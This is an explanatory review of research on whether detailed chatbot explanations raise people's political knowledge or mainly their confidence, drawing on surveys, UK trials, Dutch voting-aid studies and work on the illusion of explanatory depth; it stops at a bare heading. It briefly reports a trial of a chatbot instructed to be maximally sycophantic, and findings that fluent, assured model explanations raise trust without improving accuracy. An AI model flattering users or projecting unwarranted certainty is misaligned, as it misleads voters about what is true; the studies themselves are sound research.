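# Do detailed chatbot explanations change what people know about politics, and how sure they feel?

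## What counts as a rich explanation, as knowledge and as confidence

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions in ordinary prose. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to produce more text. Some people now ask them about politics, and researchers have begun to study what those people know after reading the answers and how sure of it they feel.

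Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a party's record on air quality. The reply might be two sentences that name a law and the year it passed, or six paragraphs on why the party backed the law, what changed afterwards and how the new rules compare with the old ones. The voter could learn more from the fuller reply, but might skim it, or finish it feeling well informed and still fail a test on the subject. Whether the fuller reply serves the voter better depends on what "fuller", "knowing" and "sure" mean, and researchers have measured each in more than one way.

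### How people use chatbots for politics

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues found in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026 and about four in ten used them to search for information. (A photo caption in McQue's NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), gives the search figure as 42% of chatbot users, but Pew's base was all adults.) Fewer people use chatbots for news. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that in August, 15% of adults got news from them at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did.

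Fewer people still use chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of U.S. adults were using them for information about the midterms in October. Of those users, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere and 40% sought suggestions on how to choose a candidate, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news account of the same survey. These percentages have a margin of error of nearly six points because the group included only 427 people. Usage is higher when the question is broader. In April, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults whether they used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 56% answered "never" (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026), so more than four in ten do so at least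 occasionally.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined the messages people sent to chatbots, rather than what they remembered doing when surveyed. It covered 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, dated 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that includes benefit forms and court rulings as well as elections. Most political messages were practical. Of these messages, 64.7% asked for information or explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, and 11.8% asked the chatbot to summarize, translate or otherwise process a document. Only 9.4% voiced an opinion or argued a case. The voter's question about air quality is therefore an example of the most common kind of political use. Political conversations also tended to be longer than others, so an explanation may reach the user over several replies.

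The three collections are not a random sample of chatbot users. The political share ranged from 3.3% in one to 18.7% in another, where people had chosen to make their conversations public. Zu also classified only what users wrote, so the figures measure how often people ask for explanations, not how much explanation they get.

### Explanatory richness

Explanatory richness is the extent to which a chatbot's answers give reasons, causes, context and detail, rather than bare facts or small talk. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) make the most direct attempt to relate it to political learning. They analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people in the United States and India discussed political issues with a chatbot. Their main measure is the explanatory ratio, the share of the chatbot's output in a conversation that is explanatory. They chose it to separate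 richness from wordiness.

Two invented answers to the voter show the difference the ratio should detect. The first is: "The party passed a clean-bus law in 2021. The city replaced 4,000 diesel buses after that. Soot in the air later fell by a tenth." The second is: "The party passed a clean-bus law in 2021. That forced the city to replace 4,000 diesel buses. With less exhaust, soot fell by a tenth." Both use 25 words in three short sentences, give the same law, number of buses and drop in soot, and make the party look good. Only the second explains why the air got cleaner.

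An answer can change in other ways without explaining any more or less. Six paragraphs of programme names, dates and budgets would be long and dense with facts but would explain almost nothing. Writing "fine particulate matter" for "soot" makes either answer harder to read without adding a reason. A sentence reporting that the opposition thinks the buses cost too much would widen the range of viewpoints but would not help the voter understand why soot fell. Furniturewala and colleagues measured several of these qualities separately: average sentence length, a school-grade score for reading difficulty, the number of distinct people, places and organizations named per word, and the number of ideas per word. They did not measure breadth of viewpoint.

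The explanatory ratio also has limits, because it measures the share of explanation in a reply and not the amount. A 40-word reply made up entirely of reasons scores higher than six paragraphs that are half reasons, even though the six paragraphs explain far more. Going by the paper's totals, the study's chatbot wrote about 71 words per turn. It was instructed to use short sentences and take one concept at a time, so even its most explanatory conversations probably looked little like the voter's six paragraphs. It was also instructed to ask the user open-ended questions, which presumably lowers the ratio without removing any explanation. This is uncertain because the appendix that defines the other measures gives no rule for deciding which passages count as explanatory.

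A rich explanation can also be false. If a wet winter had washed the soot out of the air, the answer crediting the buses would be just as rich, but it would give the voter a false belief about the cause.

### Three measures of knowledge

The 397-conversation study measured knowledge gain as a person's score on a multiple-choice test after the conversation minus their score before it. One sample question about the Democratic Party and air quality asks when four major environmental groups endorsed President Biden's re-election. Another asks how the environmental concerns of younger voters compare with those of older ones. This method is useful because answers are marked against a key, so people can't score well just by feeling informed.

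Guessing adds noise to the scores, though. Someone who guesses at random on ten four-option questions both times will gain or lose at least two points about 43% of the time. These changes largely cancel out in the average across many people, but they make it harder to detect a link between the features of particular conversations and the gains that followed.

A more serious problem is that the sample questions mostly ask what news articles reported, and much less often why something happened. A voter who understands how replacing buses cleans the air gets no credit for it on a question about endorsements, so the test can miss what a rich explanation is best placed to teach. The test also stays close to the lesson, because the researchers gave the chatbot the target questions and told it to guide users through them without giving the answers. A gain therefore shows that people learned that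 material, but it is little evidence that they know more about politics in general. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested California voters on in-depth questions about ballot initiatives, which should come closer to measuring understanding.

Other researchers measure belief. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with search engines in UK trials. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, participants rated their agreement with true and false information from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), before and after doing research. More belief in the true information and less in the false counts as a gain in knowledge.

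Someone who gives a true statement a 5 on that scale already leans towards thinking it true. If the same person gives it a 6 after a conversation, the chatbot may have supplied new evidence, or it may have repeated the claim fluently and made the person more confident without teaching them anything new. A move from 3 to 5 is different, because the person goes from doubting something true to accepting it. The average rating doesn't show whether people changed their minds or became surer of what they already believed. If 100 people rate a statement, the mean rises by one point when all of them go from 5 to 6, and also when 25 of them go from 2 to 6 and the rest stay where they were.

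Including false statements in an agreement scale helps detect whether people have simply become more agreeable, since they would then accept the false statements more readily too. It doesn't separate knowledge from confidence, because people who become surer of what they already half believed will also agree more with true statements and less with false ones. The scale is still reasonable if holding a truth firmly is part of knowing it, and a voter who barely believes something may not act on it. But because the scale combines knowledge and confidence in one number, it can't show whether confidence has grown more than knowledge.

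The same format can also measure attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers asked UK adults how much they agreed with statements of political opinion before and after a chatbot tried to persuade them, and treated movement on the scale as a change of attitude. Such a scale measures knowledge only when the statements concern matters of fact and the researchers know which are true.

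The remaining method is to ask people whether they learned anything. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), 331 people in Germany tried a voter-assistance chatbot in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. Their median rating of the statement that they had "gained more understanding of the political landscape" was 5 out of 7. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew also relied on self-reports. Three in ten US adults told them that chatbots help keep them informed, and 5% said chatbots hurt.

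Self-reports are easy to collect and cover kinds of learning that test writers did not anticipate, but they are weak evidence of knowledge. In the German study, people with a positive attitude towards AI had about three times the odds of reporting a higher gain as people with a negative attitude. Enthusiasts may have learned more, perhaps by asking better questions, or they may have overstated their gains because they liked the tool. Without a test, nobody can tell which. A report of having learned is a judgement about one's own mind, and in that respect it is closer to confidence than to knowledge.

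### Kinds of confidence

Researchers can ask how sure a person is of a specific answer, such as that the clean-bus law passed in 2021. Comparing these ratings with the correct answers lets them study calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right, and overconfidence, which is when confidence exceeds accuracy. Ash and colleagues, for instance, report overconfidence as an outcome separate from how well voters answered.

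A broader measure of confidence is how well people think they understand an issue as a whole. Furniturewala and colleagues asked people to rate this before and after each conversation. Confidence change is the later rating minus the earlier one. A belief such as "I understand air-quality policy" can't be checked against an answer key, so if the rating rises while the test score stays flat, the person may have become overconfident or may have understood something the test didn't cover.

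Confidence in the chatbot is a separate matter, and it can be high even when users feel they have learned little. In the German study, one interviewee with a master's degree and the highest level of political interest rated the chatbot's accuracy at 6 out of 7 and their own gain in knowledge at 1. A user may also doubt a chatbot's claim, check it elsewhere and end up knowing more.

Political efficacy, the most general of these attitudes, is a person's belief that they can understand politics and take part in it. It need not concern a particular issue, and people already have it when the conversation begins. Furniturewala and colleagues treated it as a characteristic that might alter what a user gets out of a chatbot, not as a measure of the chatbot's effect. A voter can have high efficacy and know nothing about air quality, or can become surer about air quality while still feeling unable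 to understand or take part in politics.

Studies that seem to disagree have often measured different items on these lists. Even a single experiment can show a tie on some measures and an advantage for the chatbot on another. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned about as much as Google users and were about as confident in what they had learned, but they did better on comprehension of what they had researched.

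Comparisons between studies can mislead more easily. In the German study, people with moderately low efficacy were more likely to report a large gain than people with the highest efficacy. In the 397-conversation study, longer conversations were associated with larger knowledge gains among high-efficacy users, with no clear link among low-efficacy users. These findings can both be true, even though they seem to conflict about who benefits, because the first is about what people felt they had learned and the second is about how test scores varied with the length of the chat.

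Three views of chatbot explanations have developed around this evidence. The first is that they teach people about the issue. The second is that detailed explanations raise confidence more than they raise knowledge. The third is that what the user does in the conversation, such as reflecting on an answer or working through a point of confusion, matters more than how much the chatbot explains.

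## The view that chatbot explanations inform people

The case that chatbot explanations inform people begins with the effort they save. A voter who wants to know whether a clean-bus law worked can search the web, but must then choose search terms, pick a page and read past unrelated material. The voter can instead ask a chatbot in ordinary words, get an answer to just that question, and ask follow-up questions about anything still unclear. If the voter then feels surer, the simplest explanation is that they now know more.

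### The argument from effort

Many people who do not understand a political question never look it up. Researchers have seen this among users of voting advice applications, websites that ask for opinions on about 30 policy statements and then show which parties agree. *In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) cites earlier research in which users had trouble with about one statement in five. Some did not know what a VAT rate was, some did not know the current rate, and others could not see why anyone would raise it. The answers were online, but users rarely looked for them and made assumptions instead.

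People are more likely to open an explanation that is easy to reach. Kamoen and colleagues added a chatbot to a copy of a Dutch voting site during the 2023 parliamentary campaign. Students in a laboratory opened at least one of its explanations for 45% of the statements. In a second experiment, people approached at hairdressers, tattoo shops and municipal buildings did so for about 24%. The students asked for the pros and cons of a proposal far more often (33% of statements) than for the meaning of a term (5%).

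Users say that chatbots make political information faster and easier to get. Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026), in *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, surveyed Scots in the week before the Scottish Parliament election. Of those who used AI for political information, 44% did so because it was faster than other sources and 36% because it was easier. The German voters in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* liked that the chatbot made complex terminology and a lack of background knowledge less of an obstacle. Ash and colleagues measured how burdensome people found it to get political information, as well as what they knew.

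A chatbot can also tailor its answers to the person asking. Semra Sevi, Donald Green and Yamil Velez developed a voting-advice chatbot that discusses whichever issues a user cares about, and tested it with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who had no party affiliation. Knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on the issues users cared about and by about 4 points on others, Sevi told Macdonald (2026), who writes for the University of Toronto. The difference is consistent with the idea that tailored answers teach best, although people may just pay more attention to their own issues. The chatbot drew its answers from official party documents, according to *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), the preprint of the same research. A general-purpose chatbot without those documents might do less well.

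There is less evidence for the benefit of follow-up questions. Participants in the Dutch experiments could type questions as well as click buttons, but they typed questions for only 1 to 3% of statements. The chatbot matched these questions to prewritten answers, and it responded correctly to 48% of them in the first experiment and 27.5% in the third. A large language model would interpret far more of them correctly. In *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026), people who were given a chatbot that ran on one such model, gpt-5-mini, sent it about three messages each, but the experiment did not test whether the later messages filled gaps left by the first answer.

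### The UK survey and trials

Luettgau and colleagues tested whether chatbots inform people as well as search engines do. They first surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. Among chatbot users, 32% had used one for political information, which amounts to 13% of eligible voters.

The researchers describe this as information relevant to people's electoral choice, but their question covered any UK current affairs or political issue over the previous four weeks. When they asked separately which sources people had used to follow UK politics, only 9% named chatbots. The share who consulted a chatbot about their vote was therefore probably below 13%. Of those who used chatbots for politics, 89% found the replies useful and 87% thought they were accurate.

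For the trials, the researchers recruited 2,858 other people in the UK. The main trial had 1,147 participants, who each rated their agreement with 16 statements on a seven-point scale. Half the statements were true and half were false, and they covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. One true statement in the pool was that more than 750,000 migrants arrived in the UK in 2023, and one false statement was that the prison population had tripled in ten years. Participants then researched two of the four issues, which the researchers picked at random, and rated their agreement again. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the rest used a search engine.

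Each person researched two of the four issues. Ratings can drift simply because people see the same claims twice, and that drift should appear on all four. Luettgau and colleagues therefore measured how much more the gap between belief in true and false statements grew on the researched issues than on the other two. They estimate the difference at 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32, so people did learn from looking things up.

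The 0.26 comes from a model of the odds that someone gives a higher rating rather than a lower one. It corresponds to multiplying those odds by about 1.3, not to a quarter of a point on the rating scale. Suppose half of a group agrees with a true statement and half also agrees with a false one. If the effect splits evenly between the two, research raises agreement with the true statement to about 53% and lowers agreement with the false one to about 47%. That is a modest gain for nearly 20 minutes of research, perhaps because people read about an issue in general, while many of the statements concerned particular figures.

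Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed the effect of research by only 0.02 (interval -0.09 to 0.13), and results were similar for all three chatbots. Research also moved people's political opinions in a progressive direction (0.23, interval 0.13 to 0.33), again with little sign of a difference between the tools.

Chatbot users spent an average of 17.9 minutes on their two issues, compared with 19.8 minutes for people using search. Luettgau and colleagues put the time saved at 6 to 10%, although the interval from their own model works out at about 7 to 15%. Both ranges amount to between one and three minutes, which supports the argument from effort only slightly.

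A separate trial with the other 1,711 participants compared GPT-4o under its default instructions with two altered versions. One version received a list of the user's opinions and an instruction to be as sycophantic as possible. The other had to argue for a randomly chosen side of the issue, using only accurate information and logical arguments. These instructions made no detectable difference to what people learned (0.03, interval -0.06 to 0.12). This result is not very surprising for the persuasive version, because its instructions ruled out false claims and it argued about policy, while the test covered facts.

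### Are chatbots as good as search engines?

Luettgau and colleagues conclude in their title that chatbots increase political knowledge "as effectively as" internet search. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, the AI Security Institute writes that the two increased knowledge to "almost exactly the same extent". The best estimates of the two gains are nearly the same, but the trial is too imprecise to establish that the tools are equally effective.

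Before the analysis, the researchers defined any difference between -0.05 and 0.05 as too small to matter. The usual rule is that two treatments are practically equal if the whole interval fits inside such a zone, and different if the whole interval lies outside it. Anything else leaves the question open. Here the interval runs from -0.09 to 0.13, past both ends of the zone, so by this rule the trial does not settle whether chatbots and search are equally good. Luettgau and colleagues instead reverse the rule, citing the fact that their interval "fully encloses" the zone as support for equality. A trial with ten participants would also give an interval wide enough to enclose the zone, but that would not be evidence that the treatments were equal.

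The interval is wide compared with the average effect of research, running from an advantage for search of about a third of that effect to an advantage for chatbots of half of it. Even if the estimate had been exactly zero, the researchers would have needed roughly five times as many participants for the interval to fit inside the zone. They did not calculate beforehand how many they would need.

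They also compared statistical models and found that adding terms for the chatbot did not improve predictions. That is a fair reason to prefer the simpler model, but the added terms would hardly improve predictions even if there were a small real difference. The trial does give good evidence against the more pessimistic view that chatbots leave people no better informed, or even worse informed, because chatbot users keep most of the gain even at the unfavourable end of the interval.

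Some of the answers that the researchers scored as correct are also doubtful. One statement they scored as true is that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy. Renewables supply about half of the country's electricity, but electricity is only part of its energy use, so a participant who learned the distinction and lowered their rating would be scored as having lost knowledge. Errors like this affect both groups. They probably make the benefit of research look smaller than it was, and they can hide a difference between the tools.

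Luettgau and colleagues' trials also did not vary how much the chatbots explained, so they cannot show whether people who got richer explanations learned more. The comparison with search doesn't show this either, since a newspaper article or a think-tank report may explain more than a chatbot's reply does. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted politicians, experts, the media, the internet and AI systems, but did not ask how well they felt they understood the issues, which is a different kind of confidence.

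### Other comparisons with search

Taylor and Richey did ask about confidence. They preregistered six hypotheses before collecting data, then compared ChatGPT, Google and no outside help in two nationally representative survey experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. In both, ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they were about level with Google users.

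The ChatGPT users had both more knowledge and more confidence, which fits the claim that confidence rises because people know more but does not prove it. A group can learn a little and become much surer, or the people who gain confidence may not be the ones who gain knowledge. The comparison with Google suggests that if looking things up makes people too sure of themselves, chatbots do not do this more than Google does. Taylor and Richey found better comprehension among ChatGPT users, which is the strongest hint in these experiments that an explanation can teach something a list of search results does not.

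Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, who expected chatbots to do worse than search engines, asked 194 people to use one or the other to research one of four long-running debates, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments on both sides before and after their research, and explained their own position. This comes closer than a true-or-false test to measuring whether people understand reasons. Chatbot users listed 2.77 new arguments on average and search users 2.58, and the quality of their reasoning was almost identical (2.82 and 2.85 out of 4). The two groups also felt equally certain of their opinions and equally sure that they had learned something.

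As in the UK trials, the absence of a difference is weaker evidence than it looks. Going by the standard errors, the data are compatible with anything from 0.4 fewer new arguments for chatbot users to 0.8 more. The debates were also familiar, which left limited room to learn. The clearest difference was in time, and it went against the argument from effort. People spent 479 seconds with the chatbot and 329 with the search engine. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that the chatbot may have been more engaging, or that participants had to read through long replies. If the long replies were the reason, reading them would have used up the time that chatting was supposed to save.

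In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, a randomized experiment in the United States and India, GPT-4o users reported larger knowledge gains than Google News users but were worse at recognizing misinformation.

Results from older chatbots may also understate what current ones can do. Luettgau and colleagues note that they did not test the newest chatbots, which can typically search the web. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have thought voters were better off with an internet search, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results, so the two tools are becoming harder to tell apart.

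### What people would do without a chatbot

Velez also asked what the alternative is, since most voters will not spend hours in a county clerk's office researching their options. In their trials, Luettgau and colleagues, Taylor and Richey, and Yu and Karatoprak Ersen all told participants to look something up and then measured how much they learned. But if chatbots make research easier, their main benefit may be that more people do it, and an experiment that makes everyone do research cannot detect that.

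The chatbot seems to add little for voters who would otherwise have searched the web, except perhaps saving them a few minutes. But some voters would otherwise have looked up nothing, and for them the better comparison is with Taylor and Richey's unaided group, or with the issues that people in the UK trials did not research. The chatbot has a clear advantage in those comparisons, because people learn something from looking things up whichever tool they use.

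The Dutch experiments come closest to testing this second case, because participants were free to ignore the chatbot and half of them had no explanations. The results are less encouraging than one would expect from the argument from effort. In the first experiment, students with the chatbot rated their own knowledge at 4.68 out of 7 on average, against 4.12 for those without it, but they answered only 3.11 of seven factual questions correctly, against 3.02. The second experiment also found higher perceived knowledge and no detectable difference in factual knowledge.

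The ratings and the test covered different topics, so together they don't establish that the chatbot gave people confidence without knowledge. Students rated their understanding of things like the parties' positions, but were tested on facts such as whether the Netherlands stores carbon dioxide underground. They had also skipped the explanations for more than half of the statements, so many of them may never have seen the relevant facts. In an earlier experiment with 229 people, Kamoen and Liebrecht (2022), in *I Need a CAVAA*, found that a similar chatbot raised both perceived and factual knowledge, although the sites they compared also differed in layout.

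The chatbot's information may help people just as much without the conversation. In their third experiment, during the 2024 European Parliament campaign, Kamoen and colleagues compared the chatbot with a site that put the same background information behind ordinary buttons. The two groups did equally well on the knowledge test and felt equally well informed. People with the ordinary buttons opened most kinds of information more often, in some cases two or three times as often. The researchers suggest that the buttons may have been more familiar, or that people with the chatbot needed fewer clicks because they could ask for exactly what they wanted and scroll back to reread it.

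## The view that detailed explanations raise confidence more than knowledge

The Dutch students who had a chatbot felt better informed but scored hardly any better on a test. According to the second view, this may be because a long, fluent explanation feels like understanding, and people judge what they know by that feeling.

Voters judge how well they understand air-quality policy by signs such as how familiar the subject sounds, rather than by first reviewing everything they know about it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) reviews research on these signs, which include fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in. Chatbots write fluently about almost anything, and a voter who has followed six smooth paragraphs on clean buses may wrongly believe they could explain the subject themselves. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a conceptual paper about people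 who take personal problems to chatbots, adds that replies often set out reasons and consequences in a neat chain. When a matter already feels clear, people are less likely to check it elsewhere.

On this view, more detailed explanations should make people feel surer but add less to their knowledge, because remembering and using an explanation takes more work than reading it. The conversations studied by Furniturewala and colleagues partly fit this view, since richer explanations were linked more directly to confidence than to knowledge.

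### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a similar error, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people tend to believe they can explain how things work in more detail than they can. Gaviria and Corredor describe the procedure, as do Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rate how well they understand a list of items, such as a zipper or a can opener, then write a step-by-step causal explanation of a few of them and rate their understanding again. They give a third rating after answering a question that requires knowing the mechanism. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rate both how much they had understood before reading it and how well they understand the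 item now.

People rate their own understanding lower once they have tried to explain something. In the original studies, ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to a later calculation that Gaviria and Corredor cite. They fell much less for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films, and didn't fall for procedures such as cooking pasta. People therefore overrate some kinds of knowledge more than others. A voter may judge correctly whether they know the year a clean-bus law passed, yet overrate their grasp of how the law cleaned the air. Detailed explanations supply causes, so people are likely to overrate their understanding most where chatbots explain most.

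Some of the fall in people's ratings may come from misreading the question rather than from overconfidence. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people first rate how well they know what a zipper does, and only later realize that the researchers meant how it works. They tested this with 83 students, telling some of them at the start to rate their knowledge of the physical workings. For those students the fall was much smaller, and for a manual air pump it disappeared. A question such as "How well do you understand air-quality policy?" is ambiguous in the same way. A voter who gives a high rating may be thinking of the policy's aims, and may understand those well.

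People's ratings of their own understanding also fall for things they have not tried to explain. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one of them and then rate all six again. Ratings of the other five fell too. In later experiments, a comparison group copied out a text instead of explaining anything, and Wilson points out in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that their ratings also fell somewhat. Part of the usual fall therefore comes from rating the same thing twice, and part from a general loss of confidence that has little to do with gaps in knowledge of the device.

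### Explaining political policies

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues applied the procedure to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). They asked 198 Americans to rate their understanding of six policies, including cap-and-trade for carbon emissions and single-payer health care. Each person then explained how two of the policies work. Average ratings of understanding for those policies fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

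People's opinions also became slightly more moderate. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongest support or opposition), the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28 among those who gave their opinion both before and after explaining. A second experiment compared people who explained how a policy works with people who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Listing reasons reduced people's sense of understanding less than explaining did, and it did not moderate their opinions. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can base their reasons on values or hearsay, whereas explaining how a policy works forces them to confront what they don't know.

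The finding that explaining a policy makes people more moderate has not held up. An entry in FORRT's online record of replications, *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, covers three preregistered attempts that failed to reproduce it. FORRT also lists *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024), a replication in which people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy.

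Participants in the three failed attempts still said they understood policies less well after explaining them, and the argument about chatbots depends only on this part of the result. But Fernbach and colleagues did not test what people knew about the policies. The drop of 0.37 points shows that people lowered their opinion of their own understanding, but not how accurate the new opinion was.

### Receiving an explanation

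The people in these experiments had to explain things themselves, which lowered their confidence by exposing gaps in their knowledge. A chatbot does the explaining for its users, so they may never notice such gaps and may finish the conversation more confident than before.

Some evidence for this view comes from outside politics. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites an experiment in which Chromik and colleagues gave people explanations of how an AI system made its decisions. The people felt they understood the system, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests a reason. People who watch an explanation of something they can observe may assume they also understand the underlying mechanism.

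People may feel that they understand something better when they learn that experts understand it, even without hearing an explanation. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, about 290 people read scientific information and rated how well they understood it. Their average rating was 3.11 when the researchers said that scientists understood it and 2.70 when they said that scientists did not. A chatbot that appears to understand everything might have the same effect.

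In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found a similar effect with internet search. In nine experiments, people who looked up explanations online came to overestimate their own knowledge. They rated themselves higher even on questions unrelated to their searches, so the searches could not have taught them the answers. According to Information Literacy (2015), a blog on research about finding information, the effect appeared even when people found nothing. It also remained when the researchers controlled for time spent and content seen. Fisher and colleagues conclude that people mistake access to information for personal understanding.

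*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the result in four experiments. People who searched for explanations gave their ability to explain higher ratings than people who read the same explanations without searching.

This supports the second view less than it seems to. Both groups had the same explanations, so the extra confidence came from searching, not from the quality or length of what people read. Typing a question into a chatbot may raise confidence in the same way that using Google does, which could be why Taylor and Richey's ChatGPT and Google users were about equally confident. To show that detailed explanations inflate confidence, researchers have to vary the explanations.

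### Longer explanations and trust in the answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied 301 people in the United States for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They used 350 multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, such as high-school physics and world history, and 336 short-answer trivia questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o answered the trivia; all three models are now old.

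A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which give a measure of its confidence that users normally don't see. Steyvers and colleagues compared this measure with the confidence of people who saw only the answer and the model's explanation. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

To measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, the researchers grouped answers by confidence. If people gave a group of answers an 80% chance of being correct and 55% were correct, the gap for that group was 25 points. The researchers then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups and ignoring whether confidence was too high or too low.

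| Model and questions | Answers correct | Gap for the model's own confidence | Gap for people reading ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 10.4 points | 26.4 points |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 15.4 points | 29.1 points |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 14.1 points | 16.5 points |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's gap came mainly from trusting the models too much. People were also bad at telling which answers to trust. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people had rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75 to 78% for the models' own confidence.

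The choice of questions accounts for some of the overconfidence. To get a mix of high and low model confidence, the researchers included more hard questions than a random sample would have. GPT-4o answered 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment, so someone who expected it to perform as well as usual would look overconfident. But this can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which did about equally well on the full set (51%) and on the questions in the experiment (50%).

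In the second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones, which the model wrote with no instruction about length, had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short ones, the researchers told the model to use as few words as possible, and the median was 24 to 34 words. The shortest replies gave only the answer and how sure the model was, with a median of 9 words. At each length, the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each person saw a given question in only one of the nine versions.

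People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected trust differently than if they didn't, though that ratio doesn't measure how much trust rose. People also trusted answers with short explanations more than answers with no explanation, and the evidence for that was even stronger. Longer explanations didn't make the answers more accurate, because the model had chosen its answer before it wrote them. They also didn't help people spot mistakes, since people rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

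Steyvers and colleagues describe this as a bias towards length, but a longer explanation usually contains more reasons as well as more words. Expanding a bare answer into a short explanation, for example, adds a reason. The experiment therefore can't show whether people were responding to the extra words or the extra reasons.

More explanation can even introduce an error. One question in the experiment was about two carts that stick together when they collide. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but one of its short explanations included the false statement that velocity is "conserved in collisions". Momentum is conserved, not velocity. A reader persuaded by this explanation would be right to trust the answer but would learn something false about physics.

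People were also more confident in an answer when its wording expressed certainty than when it expressed doubt. The researchers then estimated the effect of wording that always matched the model's own confidence, by keeping only the ratings from cases where the two agreed. People's gap fell to 15.0 points for GPT-3.5, 22.5 for PaLM 2 and 11.1 for GPT-4o. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer after seeing the model's reply. Matching the wording did not help them choose correctly, because most of them didn't know enough to improve on an answer even when they had reason to doubt it.

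People's preferences may be one reason chatbots give long, assured explanations. Companies train models partly on people's choices between replies, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this training favours longer replies because people tend to prefer detailed explanations.

The experiment measured how far people trusted a chatbot's answers to trivia questions, not how well they thought they understood politics. Politics was only one of seven topics, and participants could not ask follow-up questions. The experiment supports this view by showing that explanations can raise trust in a chatbot's answers without improving people's judgement. The effect on people's confidence in their own understanding could be smaller or absent.

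### When longer replies leave people confused

Longer replies don't always make people feel that they understand. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined what students wrote after a chatbot tutor replied to their confusion. Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, and about 10% higher odds that they were confused again. The tutor may have written more about harder problems, so length may not have caused the confusion. Concrete elaboration was associated with more understanding even after the researchers accounted for length, which suggests that added detail can make an explanation more useful without making it longer.

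The effect of length may also depend on how much information a reply contains. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) examined real conversations about finance. As replies got longer, users became less likely to ask for clarification if the replies contained relatively little information for their length, but more likely to ask if the replies were dense. The two trends crossed at about 150 to 200 words, which is longer than the typical long explanation Steyvers and colleagues used. Their result may therefore hold for a paragraph but not for the voter's six paragraphs, especially if those are full of programme names and budgets.

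Both studies are observational, and neither asked people how sure they felt. A user who asks for clarification might be lost or might have understood enough to notice a gap, and a user who says nothing might be satisfied or might have given up.

### Shallower knowledge that also feels shallower

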